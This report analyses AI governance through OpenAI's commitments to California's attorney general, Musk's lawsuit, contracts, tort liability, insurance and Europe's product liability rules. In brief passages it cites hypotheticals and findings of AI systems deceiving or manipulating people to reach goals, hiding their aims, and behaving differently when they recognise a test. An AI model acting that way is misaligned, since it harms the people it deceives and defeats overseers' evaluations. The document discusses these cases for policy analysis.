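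But the committee does not break this term by staying silent. To challenge its approval of a dangerous model, the attorney general would have to argue that its members had neglected their duties to the charity. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain reads the agreement as allowing such a case in principle, for example if the committee let a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. The group adds that the fullest description of the committee's powers is apparently in an unpublished document from September 2024, so the public can't tell exactly what their limits are.

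The terms vary a great deal in how easily the attorney general could prove a breach:

| Term | What would show a breach | Precise enough to enforce? |
|---|---|---|
| **Directors consider only the mission on safety matters** | Evidence that they weighed profits | Only in a flagrant case |
| **The committee can halt releases** | A release against its decision | Yes |
| **Senior company executives are available to meet the attorney general every quarter** | A refusal to meet | Yes |
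| **The charity gives 21 days' notice of certain changes** | A change without notice | Yes |
| **A second director serves only the charity within a year** | The list of directors | Yes |
| **Most of the company's directors are independent** | A director with a conflict of interest | Partly, because the company's board judges who is independent |
| **OpenAI continues to reduce risks to teenagers** | An end to all such measures | Hardly |

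The precise terms mostly entitle the attorney general to information. OpenAI must give him 21 days' notice of a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of the charity's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. An incomplete notice does not count, and he can hire experts at the charity's expense to examine a proposed change. He cannot veto the change, but he has those three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it.

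OpenAI and the attorney general accepted the San Francisco Superior Court in advance as the venue for disputes, which should prevent a long argument about where to sue. Ending the memorandum requires written consent from both, so OpenAI can't leave when a term becomes inconvenient. But a future attorney general could agree to end it or never enforce it, and members of the public could not enforce it themselves. The memorandum applies only to the two parties.

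The memorandum also sets no fine. A court could order OpenAI to do what it promised, but the threat of a public dispute may matter more while the company prepares to sell shares on the stock market. Each side kept its rights in other disputes, so the memorandum did not prevent the lawsuit California brought in November 2026.

### The first year of the agreement

The best evidence that the committee has real power is still Zico Kolter's testimony about the two delays it requested. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked all 20 promises against public information. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more. It thought OpenAI might be breaking three, on the directors' motives, the charity's resources and the independence of the company's board. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

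An outside group could therefore confirm only a quarter of the promises. This is a weakness of the arrangement, but it does not mean OpenAI was breaking the rest. The attorney general can ask about them at his regular meetings, but nobody has published what he has learned.

The complaint about staffing is more serious. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the charity employed anyone specifically to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the charity was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face incident. Part-time directors with no staff of their own would depend on the company's managers to tell them.

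The charity could fix this itself. The memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and technology that the charity reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the charity's board decides. But most of the charity's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be making demands of a company they help run.

The group's other complaint was that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who served only the charity. OpenAI did so on 9 September, several weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the charity's board and its safety committee. Christiano helped invent training models on human feedback and has advised the American government on AI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment met the requirement, but notes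 that only two of the charity's 11 directors now have no seat on the company's board.

Christiano is unlikely to be a compliant member. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has so far produced little of either. Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA* reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents.

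OpenAI's annual report could help. The memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. The group wanted the report to state which decisions count as safety decisions, when the committee had used its powers and how many people supported the committee. The memorandum does not require these details, so OpenAI could meet its obligation with a flattering account of its charitable grants.

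A good report would also explain who decided on OpenAI's pauses. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports the company's statement that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety, at a real disadvantage to its competitive position. If the committee asked for this pause, it would be much better evidence of the committee's influence than two undated delays. If managers decided on their own, we can learn little from it about the agreement with California.

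The charity also has financial reasons to want fast growth. It received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, and will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the safety committee towards releasing models. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, goes further and argues that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all settle conflicts in favour of financial interests, despite their different legal structures. The delays Kolter described suggest that this is not always true, but they are weak evidence because their length and cost are unknown.

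### Musk's attempt to enforce an older promise

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, alleging that its leaders had broken a promise to keep it a charity and enriched themselves. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the charity, remove Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and undo OpenAI's restructuring.

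Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (profiting unfairly at another's expense). International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, with a cut-off of November 2021 for a third claim. The jury found that Musk knew about the conduct in 2021. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal.

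The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. OpenAI argued that Musk's donations came with no commitment that it would stay a nonprofit. A donor who wants to enforce a condition should write it into the terms of the gift, with a date or an event that would show a breach. Because a company can change gradually over several years, a donor who relies on a general understanding may not know when to sue.

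OpenAI's lawyers also stressed that Musk ran a competing AI company. A rival's claim can be correct, but private plaintiffs choose their cases for their own reasons, and a founder without a competing business might never have paid for this lawsuit. Attorneys general have a public duty to supervise charities, and the regular meetings that California's attorney general holds with OpenAI should help him notice a breach before it is too late to sue.

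Musk's case made more of OpenAI's conduct public. Kolter and Taylor testified at the trial about the safety committee and the charity. Even a plaintiff who loses can reveal facts that the attorney general or the public can use.

### What developers and customers agree

Most contracts for AI are between developers and their customers. Software companies usually sell their products "as is" and disclaim liability for what goes wrong. A business customer may be able to negotiate a cap on liability instead, often set at the fees it paid over the previous year. If a bank pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million because of the model's errors, such a cap would leave the bank with $4.8 million of the loss.

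In an indemnity, the developer agrees to cover certain losses or legal claims that the customer faces, such as a claim that the model's output copied somebody else's work. A broad indemnity gives the developer a direct reason to prevent the losses it covers. But developers will offer indemnities most readily where they expect few claims, so customers with the riskiest uses are likely to get the least protection.

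Usage terms restrict the customer. They might forbid using the model for fraud or for building weapons, and the developer can cut off a customer that breaks them. This can protect people outside the contract, but they can't enforce the terms themselves. They depend on the developer to notice the violation and to give up the customer's business.

In early 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department showed how expensive it can be for a developer to insist on safety limits in its contracts. Anthropic's terms barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label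 that could also drive away military contractors. Anthropic sued in March. That month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

The restrictions were fairly definite, and Anthropic could enforce them by refusing to supply the models for those uses. The government had powers that no ordinary customer has, so it did not need to prove that Anthropic had broken a contract. Bargaining could not protect Anthropic against the state, as Acemoglu and Johnson's distinction in *Unbundling Institutions* would suggest. The litigation was mainly about what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms.

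The department could also buy from someone else. OpenAI made an agreement with the department at about the same time, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the safety committee reviewed that contract. If a customer can find another supplier with looser terms, one developer's refusal may change who supplies the model but not how the customer uses AI.

### Whether customers will pay for safer models

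Customers can also push developers towards more safety, by paying more for a model that makes fewer costly mistakes. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of this. A single developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give wrong advice about cancelling a booking. The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates its fee with the developer, decides how much extra training to do itself, and competes for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

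*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

Here *n* is the amount of safety training the developer does and *k* is the amount the agency does. The agency's cost would be *a* with a perfectly trained model, and *b* measures how expensive the remaining accidents are. The exponent ρ is below one because the developer's general training suits the agency's work less well than the agency's own training does, and β measures how quickly training reduces accidents. More training by either side lowers the agency's cost.

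In the basic version of the model, accidents cost the developer nothing directly. It still has a reason to prevent them, because agencies will pay higher fees for a safer system, but it may do too little. Suppose extra training costs $30 million and saves five agencies $10 million each, or $50 million in total. If the developer can capture only 40% of that through higher fees, it would receive $20 million, so it does not do the training. The agencies would gain by paying it more, but each negotiates separately, and none has enough reason to pay for a benefit that its rivals also get.

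Competition has a better effect on the agencies' own spending. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so agencies in the model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The developer invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed, because charging by use makes the agencies use the system less.

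Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum level of safety does not reduce total investment in safety, although too strict a minimum could make the developer leave the market. This result assumes perfect enforcement, with an audit that works and fines large enough to deter all cheating. The examples of factories in Gujarat and employers in New York show that this is a strong assumption. The agencies in the model also know how much safety training the developer has done, whereas a real customer may have to rely on what the developer tells them.

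The model is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how much more customers actually pay for safety. It also covers ordinary errors but not catastrophes. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing chatbots, but it has little commercial reason to pay for better protection against bioweapons, because most of the victims would be people it has never dealt with.

### Should contracts replace lawsuits?

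Dean Ball has argued for relying much more on contracts. In an early 2025 Hyperdimensional essay, *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warned that courts might soon extend liability for accidental harm to AI developers, and that unpredictable verdicts could slow innovation. He would prefer that developers and business customers agree in advance on who pays for foreseeable harm.

In his proposal, AI systems would negotiate these contracts for both sides. A developer might cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist automating its paperwork, but much less for a hospital. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance, and developers would have to publish basic information about how they trained and tested their models. In return, participating developers would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for harm that do not depend on a contract.

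The proposal has advantages for customers. Before buying a system, a business would know how much it could recover and could compare developers' terms, whereas now it might have to wait years for a jury's decision. Contracts can also deal with thousands of different uses in more detail than one statute could.

A reply published below the essay objects that this misses the main question of what happens to an injured person who has no contract with the developer. Nobody is obliged to make a contract with every AI company whose products might hurt them. The terms a bystander would accept also depend on what they could win in court without a contract. If they could win nothing, the developer has little reason to offer them anything.

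An example shows how much this matters. Suppose a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 10% to 2%, and the accident would cost the customer $5 million and strangers $20 million. The precaution is worth buying, because it reduces the expected loss by $2 million:

8% × ($5 million + $20 million) = $2 million

A $1 million precaution saves the developer and its customer only $400,000 in total (8% of $5 million), however their contract divides the risk, so they won't pay for it. If people outside the contract can recover their losses from the developer, the precaution saves another $1.6 million and is worth the cost.

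Ball's contracts could include compensation for third parties, and legislators could make that a condition of the shield. This would answer much of the objection if the compensation came close to covering the full harm. But legislators would then be the ones protecting third parties, since neither side of the contract had a reason to bargain for them.

Ball also concedes that contracts would probably not cover catastrophes, such as a pandemic that a company accidentally causes while using AI for drug research. He doubts that liability alone does much to prevent them, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. For catastrophes, he suggests narrow technical standards or, once people understand the risks better, a collective insurance scheme like the one for American nuclear power.

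## Liability for harm and the insurance that covers it

A third party injured by an AI model usually has no contract with the developer, so they have to rely on tort law. The threat of a tort claim makes a developer more careful only if victims can win their cases and the developer or its insurer can pay.

### How liability changes the care a developer takes

Let *x* be what a developer spends on care before releasing a model, for example on tests and safeguards. Let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the model then causes serious harm, which falls as *x* rises, and let *L* be the damages the developer would pay. Its expected cost is:

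*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) surveys what follows from this model. If damages equal the full harm, the level of care that minimises this sum is also the best level for society. In the invented example below, the harm is $500 million.

| Spending on care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $50 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | 5% | $25 million | $35 million |
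| $20 million | 2% | $10 million | $30 million |
| $30 million | 1.5% | $7.5 million | $37.5 million |

The best choice is to spend $20 million. Raising spending from $10 million to $20 million prevents $15 million of expected harm, but the next $10 million prevents only $2.5 million.

Under strict liability, the developer bears the total in the last column, so it spends $20 million. Under negligence, it owes damages only if it took less than reasonable care, which a well-informed court would set at $20 million. Its total cost would then average $50 million if it spent nothing on care and $35 million if it spent $10 million, but only $20 million if it spent $20 million, because it would owe no damages. It therefore takes the same care under either rule.

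Even a careful developer has a 2% chance of causing an accident, which amounts to $10 million of expected harm. The developer bears this harm under strict liability, while the victims bear it under negligence. Suppose a release would earn the developer $25 million before these costs. The developer will release the model under negligence, where its cost is $20 million, but not under strict liability, where its cost is $30 million. If nobody else benefits from the model, strict liability gives the better result. But if users would gain another $10 million beyond what they pay, strict liability prevents a release worth $35 million in total, which is more than its $30 million cost. Van der Merwe and colleagues give this as a reason to be cautious about strict liability for AI.

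Negligence also requires more of the court, which has to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the developer took. Its standard can't cover anything it can't observe. A judge can check whether a developer ran a test, but can hardly check how attentively the engineers read the results. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to do both well.

### When the harm exceeds what the developer owns

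A company that can't pay the full damages it might owe is "judgment-proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person can lose at most $30,000, so the other $70,000 of harm doesn't affect how careful they are.

In the example above, the harm is still $500 million, but now the developer may own less than that:

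| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Care under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| $300 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $500 million | $20 million | $20 million |

If the developer has $100 million, ignoring safety altogether costs it only $10 million on average, which is no more than the cheapest precaution. If it has $300 million, its expected cost under strict liability is $30 million if it spends nothing on safety, $25 million if it spends $10 million, and $26 million if it spends $20 million, so it spends $10 million. Under negligence, it spends $20 million because this frees it from liability entirely. Shavell showed that, in general, being judgment-proof weakens care less under negligence than under strict liability.

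Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, or the investors might have pulled out. Both companies have since grown a great deal. Trout put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion, and by early 2026 it was roughly ten times that.

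Trout concluded that developers' inability to pay damages was not the industry's main problem. But the law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, considers a disaster in which an AI system kills a million people. At an illustrative $10 million per death, the damages would be $10 trillion, or 500 times the sum that Trout tested. No developer could pay that. The two views are compatible because liability can give a rich developer a strong reason to prevent a $1 billion cyberattack, but once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a tenfold increase in the harm costs it nothing more.

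Trout also doubts that the simple model describes these companies well. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share and the overconfidence of young companies matter more. If he is right, liability may also achieve less than hoped, because it works by putting the company's money at risk.

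### When to use liability and when to use regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies know more than officials about their own risks, because it leaves them to find the cheapest precautions. AI developers know far more about their models than the AI Office's few dozen safety staff. But they are unsure how dangerous the models are, and a developer that underestimates the danger will take too little care. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. The developer most eager to release a powerful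 model may likewise be the one that has most underestimated the risk, but a regulator can require it to take precautions anyway.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company could not pay for the harm, because under regulation the company only has to be able to afford the precaution. This applies to small developers in general, and to all developers for catastrophes.

Regulation is also better where companies are unlikely to be sued for the harm they cause. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Election interference may damage a whole country without giving any one person a legal claim. Some victims can't afford to sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that people often ask an AI system for legal help because they have no lawyer, but they would need one to sue over bad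 advice.

Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation because courts get involved only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise careful companies too. The saving is large for an activity like driving, which involves millions of people. It is much smaller for a dozen frontier developers, and a lawsuit about how a model behaved could require years of work from expensive experts.

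These considerations suggest leaving everyday errors, such as a chatbot's wrong advice about a refund, mostly to liability and using regulation for the risk of catastrophe. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulators set imperfect standards because they lack knowledge, and liability gives companies a reason to do more than those standards require. Regulation restrains companies that expect to escape a lawsuit or go bankrupt.

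Van der Merwe and colleagues also favour using both liability and regulation for AI, but would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. Weil would give liability the larger role. He argues that nobody yet knows which precautions would make advanced AI safe, so a regulator can't write adequate rules, short of banning models above a certain capability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that liability requires less political agreement about the risks. If AI turns out to cause little harm, developers will pay little. This advantage is smallest for catastrophes, where waiting to see who was right about the risks could be disastrous.

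### What a victim has to prove

Victims have to show that the developer's conduct caused their loss. One company may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third built an agent with it, and each can blame the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that current law often exposes the wrong person to liability. An employee who approves an agent's final step may be liable, while the designer of the faulty memory system that led to the error is not.

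The case is harder still if a criminal misused the model. Courts may decide that the criminal's act, rather than the developer's carelessness, legally caused the harm, particularly if nobody could have foreseen the misuse. AI developers have publicly warned about hackers and bioterrorists, so they would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable misuse, because the courts thought such liability would be bad policy. American states could therefore differ on whether AI developers are liable for misuse.

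Weil thinks developers would often win under current law. If a user got around a model's safeguards and ran a huge scam, a court would probably not find the developer negligent if it had done the usual tests and training, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. After a car accident, courts usually ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. They are similarly unlikely to ask whether a company should have released such a poorly understood model.

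*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes limiting this defence. A developer that blamed a user for defeating its safeguards would have to prove who did it and how, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead protect developers from tort claims over users' misuse if they joined a private certification scheme. Weil and Arnold object that such protection would greatly weaken developers' reasons to take precautions the scheme did not require.

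Victims might avoid having to prove negligence by suing over a defective product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found that American courts had rarely considered whether software was a product, and had usually decided it was not unless it was part of a physical object. Even if a court accepts that software is a product, this may help the victim less than it seems to. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that "strict" product liability has become much like negligence for faults in a product's design or warnings. The victim has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Liability remains strict for manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle from a good production line. When a model causes harm by behaving as it was trained to, the fault looks more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

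The developer holds most of the evidence. Its test results, monitoring logs and staff messages may show that it knew about a danger, and *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts accept internal safety reports as proof of such knowledge. But victims normally get these documents only after filing a case, and they need some evidence to file one. The use of internal reports as proof also gives developers a reason not to investigate risks or write them down. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require developers to document risks, treat the documents as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for certain risks, so that developers gain less by not knowing about them.

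### How standards and policies become evidence of care

In a negligence case, what other developers do is useful but not conclusive evidence of reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat that had no working radio to receive weather warnings. Tugboats commonly had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

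The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea as a formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the example at the start of this section, a developer that spent only $10 million would be negligent, because another $10 million would have prevented $15 million of expected harm. If all AI developers leave out a cheap and effective safeguard, a court can find all of them negligent.

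Voluntary standards can therefore have legal force. Kierans and colleagues argue that a court could use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the American standards agency NIST, to judge whether a developer acted reasonably.

American courts also generally let a jury see a company's own policy as evidence, but they usually do not treat breaking it as negligence in itself, because that would penalise companies for setting themselves a higher standard than the law does. Suppose a developer's policy requires a test of hacking ability before every release, but the developer skips the test to meet a deadline and the model later breaks into a hospital's computers. The policy helps the hospital show that the developer knew about the danger and thought the test was practical. The hospital would still have to show that the test would have led the developer to prevent the break-in.

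This gives legal weight to policies that developers call voluntary. A victim could show a jury Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, even though each company named another document under SB 53. A policy that a company has since weakened could still help show what the company knew and when.

Developers therefore have another reason to promise less, though a weaker one than under SB 53. In a negligence case, the victim can compare a vague framework with the stricter ones that rivals follow and argue that the developer should have met the same standard. A good policy can also help a developer that followed it, although judges may defer to such policies too readily, as Edelman found in employment cases.

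### Weil's proposal for near misses

Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make it subject to strict liability. This would make compensation easier to win, but some disasters would still be too large to pay for. He therefore also wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a small accident shows that the developer risked a catastrophe.

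In his example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, which nobody intended, and some suffer terrible side effects. The system has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. The developer would pay for the injuries and for its share of the larger risk.

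The proposal depends on how many near misses come before each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and a court can collect at most $20 billion from a developer and its insurers. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages of $10 billion for each near miss would cover the full expected harm. If there are only ten, the damages for each would have to be $1 trillion, far more than the court could collect. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

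Warnings may be rarest for the most dangerous systems. A model that is good at hiding its aims might not cause any small accidents. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal near misses if admitting one could cost them billions.

Courts would have to set damages for a disaster that did not happen, and experts disagree greatly about the odds. If a jury decided that one near miss in 10,000 would have become a catastrophe, rather than one in 1,000, the award in the example would fall from $10 billion to $1 billion. Weil calls for research on how to make such estimates.

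American constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If the patients in Weil's example won $10 million for their injuries, they could rarely expect more than about $90 million in punitive damages, far less than his proposal requires.

Weil also concedes that liability would not produce enough safety research. A developer that discovers a better way to control its models pays the whole cost of the research but shares the benefit with its rivals. He suggests prizes and public funding for such research.

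### What liability did to pilots and doctors

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that small aircraft became less likely to have an accident after they reached 18 years old, the age at which a 1994 American law largely freed their manufacturers from liability. The theory predicts that accidents become more common when the law protects a manufacturer from lawsuits. Pilots and owners also seemed to behave more carefully once an aircraft passed that age, apparently because they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

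This finding contradicts the simple model above, in which only the injurer can prevent accidents. Shavell's survey also covers accidents that both sides can prevent, where full compensation can make victims careless. The study provides little evidence on whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer aircraft, because they had designed these aircraft at least 18 years earlier. For AI, the finding applies best to business customers, who can supervise an agent or limit its access. A hospital attacked by somebody else's agent can protect its network, but it cannot control how anyone trains or uses the model.

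Doctors are a better test of whether liability makes people more careful towards others. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, compared American states that had changed their malpractice laws. Some states had switched from judging doctors by the customs of local doctors to using a national standard. The quality of treatment seemed to improve where the new standard required better care, but Frakes and Jena found no evidence that it fell where the new standard required less. They also found no evidence of a decline after states capped damages for losses such as pain and suffering.

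The result for caps fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that lower damages lead to less care. The amount may have made little difference because insurers pay most malpractice damages, and because doctors also have professional pride and a reputation to protect. The other results suggest that a clear and demanding standard can change behaviour even if larger damages do not. If AI developers respond in the same way, a definition of good testing from courts or regulators may matter more than large jury awards. But medicine has well-established standards that a court can adopt, and frontier AI has few.

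### How insurers can act as regulators

Insurance can strengthen or weaken a developer's reason to take care. Suppose the developer in the first example buys full cover for the $500 million harm. If the insurer can see how careful the developer is, the premium will reflect the risk. The developer will then spend $20 million on care, as it would under strict liability without insurance, and pay a premium of about $10 million. If the insurer can't see this and charges every developer the same, extra care won't lower the developer's premium, so it will spend nothing on care. The chance of harm then rises to 10%, and the insurer has to charge $50 million to break even. Economists call this loss of care moral hazard.

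Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. A developer with $100 million in assets that took proper care would pay a $10 million premium for full cover, but $8 million of that would cover losses its victims would otherwise bear. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as many do for drivers. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that this tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful a company is, and to weaken care if they can't. Compulsory insurance may also shut out small companies whose work is worth the risk. Weil and Arnold add that it achieves little if victims can't win in court, because insurers then have few payouts to prevent.

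An insurer could charge an AI developer less if the developer monitored its agents, or refuse to cover a release until outside evaluators had tested the model. It could send inspectors to check that the monitoring was switched on, and refuse to pay claims if the developer had switched it off. It could also require the developer to pay the first part of any loss.

Insurers have done such things before. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of American workplaces. In the 1910s new laws made employers liable for injuries to their workers, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices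 also changed greatly in those years, so the fall can't be attributed to insurers alone. Trout now works for a company that insures AI risks, although he finished his research before he joined it.

### The lessons of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent. In 2012 the American government hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and reward companies for adopting them. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that this did not happen. Insurers mostly sent customers long questionnaires, on which a company could truthfully say that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Most insurers set premiums by the customer's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little. Insurers also misjudged the risk, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them.

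Insurers sometimes reduced their chance of having to pay without reducing the chance of harm. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards were in place during an attack, in case a plaintiff used the record in court. Insurers then lost the information they needed to learn which safeguards worked.

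Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some measures to require, such as a second proof of identity when staff log in. He also argues that crude premiums do some good, because they rise as a company does more of a risky activity. A developer might then release fewer models, or release them more slowly, but it would still have no financial reason to make each one safer.

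Both sides have a point, but the improvement came slowly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and says it never developed a good way to verify customers' claims about their security. AI changes faster than that. Insurers also can't easily check which models a customer is using or whether the safeguards it describes exist. They can test an AI system before they insure it, which Trout considers an advantage over early nuclear power, where nobody could easily stage an accident as a test. But AI models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results may not predict how a model will behave in use.

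Schwarcz, Wolff and Trout want governments to require more disclosure, because insurers can't price risks that companies hide. But Schwarcz and Wolff think only regulation made before harm occurs is likely to change developers' behaviour much, while Trout thinks insurers could bring about a large part of that change if governments arrange the market well.

### Who would insure a catastrophe

Trout and colleagues found that most of insurers' exposure to AI was in ordinary policies that did not mention it, and that some insurers had begun to exclude AI from cover. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the market to adapt. They point out that cyber insurance also began with small amounts of specialised cover and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States.

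That is plausible for common and moderate losses. Catastrophes are harder to insure because one could hit many customers at once. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of the AI systems that businesses use, so one fault could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders. Existing policies also almost always exclude losses from war, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already faced.

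He proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would pay according to its risk, and the mutual would inspect its members and set safety standards. A dozen developers are too few to spread the cost of a catastrophe well, so the main benefit would be the inspections. Because members would help pay for each other's accidents, each would have a reason to want the others inspected properly. A large company can instead set up a subsidiary to insure itself, but the subsidiary would be unlikely to discipline its parent.

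A mutual insurer already covers some of the risks of American nuclear plants. The government's nuclear regulator also oversees its members, so their record does not show what a mutual would achieve alone. Federal law caps the plants' liability for accidents. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the main aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes, because a company has no financial reason to avoid harm above the cap.

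AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, which pay investors high interest but lose them some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would demand more interest from a developer they considered careless, which would give the developer a reason to be more careful. Like insurers, though, they would need reliable information about what happens inside the company.

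### Europe's two directives

The European Union has removed some of the legal obstacles for people injured by AI. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, states that software, including AI, is a product. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. The 1985 directive it replaces still governs older products.

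Victims do not have to prove negligence, but they must prove that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The directive makes this easier by letting a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if the victim presents a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It can also be liable if an update under its control makes the product defective after release.

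Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. A company may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has chosen to exclude this defence. Frontier developers may use this defence often, because nobody fully understands how their models work.

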